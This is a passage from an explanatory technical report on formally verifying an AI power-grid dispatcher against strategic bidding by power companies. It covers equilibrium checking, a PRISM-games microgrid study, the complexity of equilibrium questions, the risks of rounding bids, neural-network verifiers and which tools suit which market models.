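| All 500 MW | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 90 MW held back | 6,000 | Yes | No, it is 40 MW short |
| 150 MW held back | 2,000 | No | No, it is 100 MW short |

The grid avoids a shortage in at least one equilibrium but not in all of them, and a safety proof must cover all of them. A program that answers E-Nash questions can still help if the modeller asks whether any equilibrium has a shortage, rather than whether one avoids it. If no equilibrium has a shortage, they are all safe.

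*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) uses a version of rational verification that suits an AI dispatcher well. It fixes one player's strategy, here the dispatcher's, and checks whether a property holds in every equilibrium among the other players. If they have no equilibrium, the dispatcher passes trivially (see section 8). Brice therefore finds the smallest ε for which the other players have an approximate equilibrium, in which none of them can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and checks the property in every approximate equilibrium for that ε.

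Rational verification covers more behaviour than the one-hour models of section 2 because strategies can depend on everything that has happened so far. In the games that Gutierrez and colleagues analyse, a course of events can be an equilibrium if the other players could punish anyone who departed from it to do better. This includes companies keeping prices high because they fear retaliation, so tacit collusion no longer needs a separate model. Allowing such strategies also enlarges the set of equilibria, and a dispatcher has to be safe in all of them.

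How the model scores profit also matters. If each company maximises its average profit over an infinite future, an equilibrium can include a week without supply, because one week doesn't change the average. Economists would usually give later profits less weight. But Brice shows that, with this weighting, a general method for checking every equilibrium would also solve the *target discounted-sum problem*, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can do that.

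### A microgrid where households gained by breaking the rules

In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues built PRISM-games, a model checker for systems with competing participants. They tried it on a demand-management scheme meant to stop households in a *microgrid* from all using electricity at once. A microgrid is a neighbourhood that meets its demand from local sources such as wind and solar power.

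At each step, a manager contacts one household at random. The household may have a job to run, such as a load of washing, with a probability that follows a daily demand curve. Each job lasts one to four steps. The cost of running a job for one step equals the number of jobs running during that step, so four simultaneous jobs cost four units each, or 16 in total. Under the protocol, a household starts its job if the cost is below an agreed limit. Otherwise, it starts the job only with an agreed probability, so it may have to wait.

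The scheme's designers had shown in simulations that it lowered peak demand and total cost if every household followed the protocol. Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption. They measured the value a household gets as the number of jobs running divided by their cost, and added it up over three days of 16 steps each. For groups of every size, they then used PRISM-games to compute the highest expected value per household that the group could guarantee itself if its members were free to ignore the limit.

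Single households and small groups could guarantee themselves more than any larger group could, so each household had a reason to let the others wait. Chen and colleagues fixed the scheme by letting the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. After this change, households did best when they all cooperated, and small groups no longer gained by breaking away.

This example shows what such software can add to simulation. It searched for the best way to abuse the rules, so nobody had to think of one beforehand. It also tested groups of participants changing strategy together, whereas Nash equilibrium and exploitability (the measure in section 5) only cover one participant changing at a time.

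Chen and colleagues could not analyse more than seven households, far fewer than a grid serves. The model had 743,904 states with five households, 2,384,369 with six and 6,241,312 with seven. The seven-household version took about 21 minutes to build and check. Even if each further household only doubled the number of states, 20 households would need about 51 billion.

The households' choices were also much simpler than a power company's. They decided whether to start a job, not what price to ask, and they acted one at a time, whereas companies in a wholesale market submit offers without seeing their rivals' offers. *Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016), a later study of houses sharing solar power, describes simultaneous choices as the natural model. PRISM could handle only turns, so the modellers put the houses in a random order at each step. Kwiatkowska,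 Norman and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* by developing methods for simultaneous moves.

### How hard are the equilibrium questions?

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them can grow with the size of the input. Two recent papers analyze models that include random events, as any realistic model of wind and breakdowns must. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies equilibria among many players, and *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) studies games against a single opponent.

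| Question | Random events? | Known difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a property hold, with no strategic players? | No | Polynomial memory | Gutierrez and colleagues |
| Does it hold in some equilibrium, if each player has a yes-or-no goal in temporal logic? | No | 2EXPTIME-complete | Gutierrez and colleagues |
| Does it hold in some equilibrium, if each player maximises average profit? | No | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete for simpler properties | Gutierrez and colleagues |
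| Does every equilibrium keep one player's average payoff above a threshold? | No | coNP-complete | Brice |
| Is there an equilibrium with every player's expected payoff in a given range? | Yes | Undecidable, even with ten players | Henzinger and Thejaswini |
| Is the risk clearly above or clearly below a limit, against one opponent? | Yes | In both NP and coNP | Asadi and Chatterjee |

The time needed to solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power of 2^n, where n is the size of the input. This is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10^308 when n is 10. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may still take exponential time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Finding the certificate may still take very long.

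*Undecidable* means that no program can answer correctly for every game. A modeller can put a question about blackouts in the form in the fifth row by adding a dummy player who is paid 1 in a shortage and nothing otherwise, so there is no general exact method for answering such questions. This result applies to games without a fixed length. If the model covers only the next 48 half-hours, with a finite list of offers, a program can always settle the question in principle, but it may take longer than the period being modelled. Gutierrez and colleagues also cite proofs that rational verification is undecidable when players can't see everything that happens, which is relevant here because power companies can't see one another's contracts.

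Henzinger and Thejaswini avoid this obstacle by accepting approximate answers. Their algorithm returns "yes" if an equilibrium with the given payoffs exists, and "no" if there isn't even an approximate equilibrium with payoffs close to those given. In all other cases, it may return either answer. When used to check for a dangerous equilibrium, the algorithm may therefore raise a false alarm but won't miss one that exists, which is the safer kind of error. It still takes exponential time.

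Asadi and Chatterjee's result means that the opponent method has short certificates for both danger and safety. Suppose the acceptable risk is 1%, and the question is whether the opponent can push the risk above 1.1% or the dispatcher can hold it below 0.9%. There is a short certificate for whichever is true. In the equilibrium method, a dangerous equilibrium can serve as its own certificate, since a program can confirm that nobody gains by deviating, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for showing that no dangerous equilibrium exists. A verifier is supposed to produce certificates of safety, so this difference favours the opponent method.

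These results all describe the worst case, and particular markets can be much easier. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that finding even one equilibrium, exact or approximate, is hard in general, but the Cournot equilibrium of five companies in section 2 took only a little algebra. That worked because the companies were identical, with smooth costs and no network. Start-up costs, stepped bids and limits on power lines remove most of these simplifications.

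Braverman, Ko and Weinstein gave a well-known reason for pessimism in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*. They showed that finding an approximate equilibrium with a good total payoff is slow even for two players if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted it. The refutation removes this argument against a fast method for finding such equilibria, but it doesn't provide one. The results in the table don't depend on the conjecture.

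Even writing down the game is difficult for a market with hundreds of units. The table gives difficulty relative to the size of the game, and when players act simultaneously, the game needs an entry for every combination of their choices. Twenty companies with ten possible offers each have 10^20 combinations in every state. If 200 units can each offer one of four quantities, there are about 10^120. Continuous bids give infinitely many combinations, so the modeller has to round the bids to a finite set of values.

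Rounding can make an unsafe market look safe. Suppose each of the five companies in section 2 can produce only 0, 600, 1,200, 1,800 or 2,400 MW. There are just 3,125 combinations, and in the only pure Cournot equilibrium each company produces 1,800 MW. Their total output is then 1,556 MW lower than if they all offered at marginal cost. Without rounding, the Cournot shortfall is 1,649 MW. A verifier using the rounded model would certify 1,600 MW of reserve as enough, and the grid would be 49 MW short. A proof based on rounded bids therefore has to put a limit on the rounding error and add that limit to the reserve.

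### What has become faster since 2025

The newest tools for checking games still handle few players. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games so that a modeller can give a probability as a range, such as an 8–12% chance that a plant is broken, and the program assumes the worst value in that range. On a computer with 16 GB of memory and a two-hour limit, it checked models with over two million states when the two sides had opposing goals, and about 0.4 million when it looked for equilibria. These models have two players, or two teams. Running time seemed to depend more on the number of actions than on the number of states, which is a problem for markets, where bidders have many possible actions. In the main tests, each side had fewer than four actions on average.

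The program also looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is the highest combined profit if the players are power companies. A good result for that equilibrium wouldn't show that the others are safe.

Verification of the dispatcher is more advanced. If the dispatcher is a neural network, the verifier has to show that the network's output is acceptable for every input in some range. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains that early methods translated the network into a mixed-integer program, which is exact but works only for moderately sized networks. Newer methods, such as the CROWN family, instead calculate a lower limit on the safety margin. If this limit is above zero for every input in the range, the network is safe over that range.

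A lower limit can be too pessimistic, and the usual remedy is to split the range of inputs. For example, suppose the margin is 60 MW plus one quantity minus another, where both lie between 0 and 100 MW and are always equal. The true margin is then always 60 MW, but a verifier that treats the quantities separately gets a lower limit of −40 MW and can't prove safety. If it checks 0–50 MW and 50–100 MW separately, the lower limit is 10 MW in each half, which is enough to prove safety.

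*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of these tools, lists power system regulation among the uses of neural controllers and explains how to train a controller together with a certificate of its safety. Larger systems are still hard to verify. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves its results for small power systems but only tests them on medium-sized ones. It argues that success in both the proofs and the tests makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized systems almost certain, which is a reasonable engineering judgement but not a proof.

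These tools can treat each company's offer as another input with a range. A modeller might allow each company to offer anything between 60% and 100% of its capacity, and the verifier would cover every combination of offers. This is the opponent method again, and the guarantee does not cover a company that offers 50%.

AI systems can now also write the proofs. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct used to scale poorly with the software's size, and expects AI to change this. For grids, one approach of interest in Ammann's programme is *neural certificates*. One example is a learned function that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step, whatever the disturbance, the system must settle. Finding such a function is hard, so an AI system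 does it, and a small trusted program checks the result.

### What faster proving can't settle

Most companies on the Texas grid in 2002 did not bid as any equilibrium predicts. Even a flawless proof, covering the whole grid, that no equilibrium leads to a shortage would therefore not have applied to them. More computing power would not have revealed their contracts either.

Proofs that take little effort to run could still help people judge the assumptions about behaviour. An operator could have the software repeat the proof for thousands of behaviour sets and find the largest withdrawal that the dispatcher can handle. People who know the companies could then discuss whether a larger one is plausible, which is easier to judge than what each company will bid. AI systems could also search for profitable strategies that the modeller had overlooked, much as PRISM-games did with the households.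 Finding one would show that the behaviour set is too narrow, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the set is broad enough, since a trader with more at stake might search harder.

### Which market models can the tools take today?

All the models of bidders in earlier sections can go into some existing tool, if the modeller simplifies them enough.

| Model of bidders | Simplified form | Suitable tool |
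|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed offers | One opponent with limits on what it can withdraw | Optimisation solver, neural-network verifier or PRISM-games |
| Cournot | A few companies with a few possible quantities each | Mixed-integer program, or PRISM-games with two players or teams |
| Supply function equilibrium | A few companies with a short list of bid curves each | The same as for Cournot |
| Cognitive hierarchy | One fixed offer for each company at each level, with a probability for each level | Ordinary probabilistic model checker |
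| Agent-based simulator | Agents that have stopped learning | Probabilistic model checker, or neural-network verifier for small networks |

The set of allowed offers is the easiest to scale up. If the operator can always decline an offer it doesn't need, extra capacity on offer never harms the grid, so the verifier only has to check the smallest offers in the set, not the 10^120 other combinations. This shortcut doesn't cover a plant that produces more than the operator asked for, which could overload a power line.

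The mixed-integer program of section 8 is probably the most practical choice for the equilibrium models because it can handle several companies at once, although it covers only one round of bidding. Tools for rational verification can follow a market over time, but the participants' goals must be simpler. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents the EVE system, which takes each participant's goal as a temporal-logic formula that is either true or false. EVE can therefore represent a company that aims to sell at over £100 again and again, but not one that aims to earn as much as possible.

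A simulator is simpler to check once its agents have stopped learning, because each then follows a fixed rule and there is no equilibrium to find. The result covers only those agents, so if the modeller retrains them from a different starting point, the verifier has to check the simulator again.

A model with a network also has to specify who moves first. *When Nash Meets Stackelberg* (2019) describes energy-market models in which the generators lead and the network operator follows. *Equilibria in Network Constrained Markets with System Operator* (2025) compares this sequence with simultaneous moves. Under certain conditions, the simultaneous version always has an equilibrium, while the sequential version may have none, even in an example with two producers. For some values in that example, both versions have an equilibrium, but a line is congested only in the simultaneous one. An AI dispatcher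 that acts after seeing the companies' offers belongs in the sequential version.
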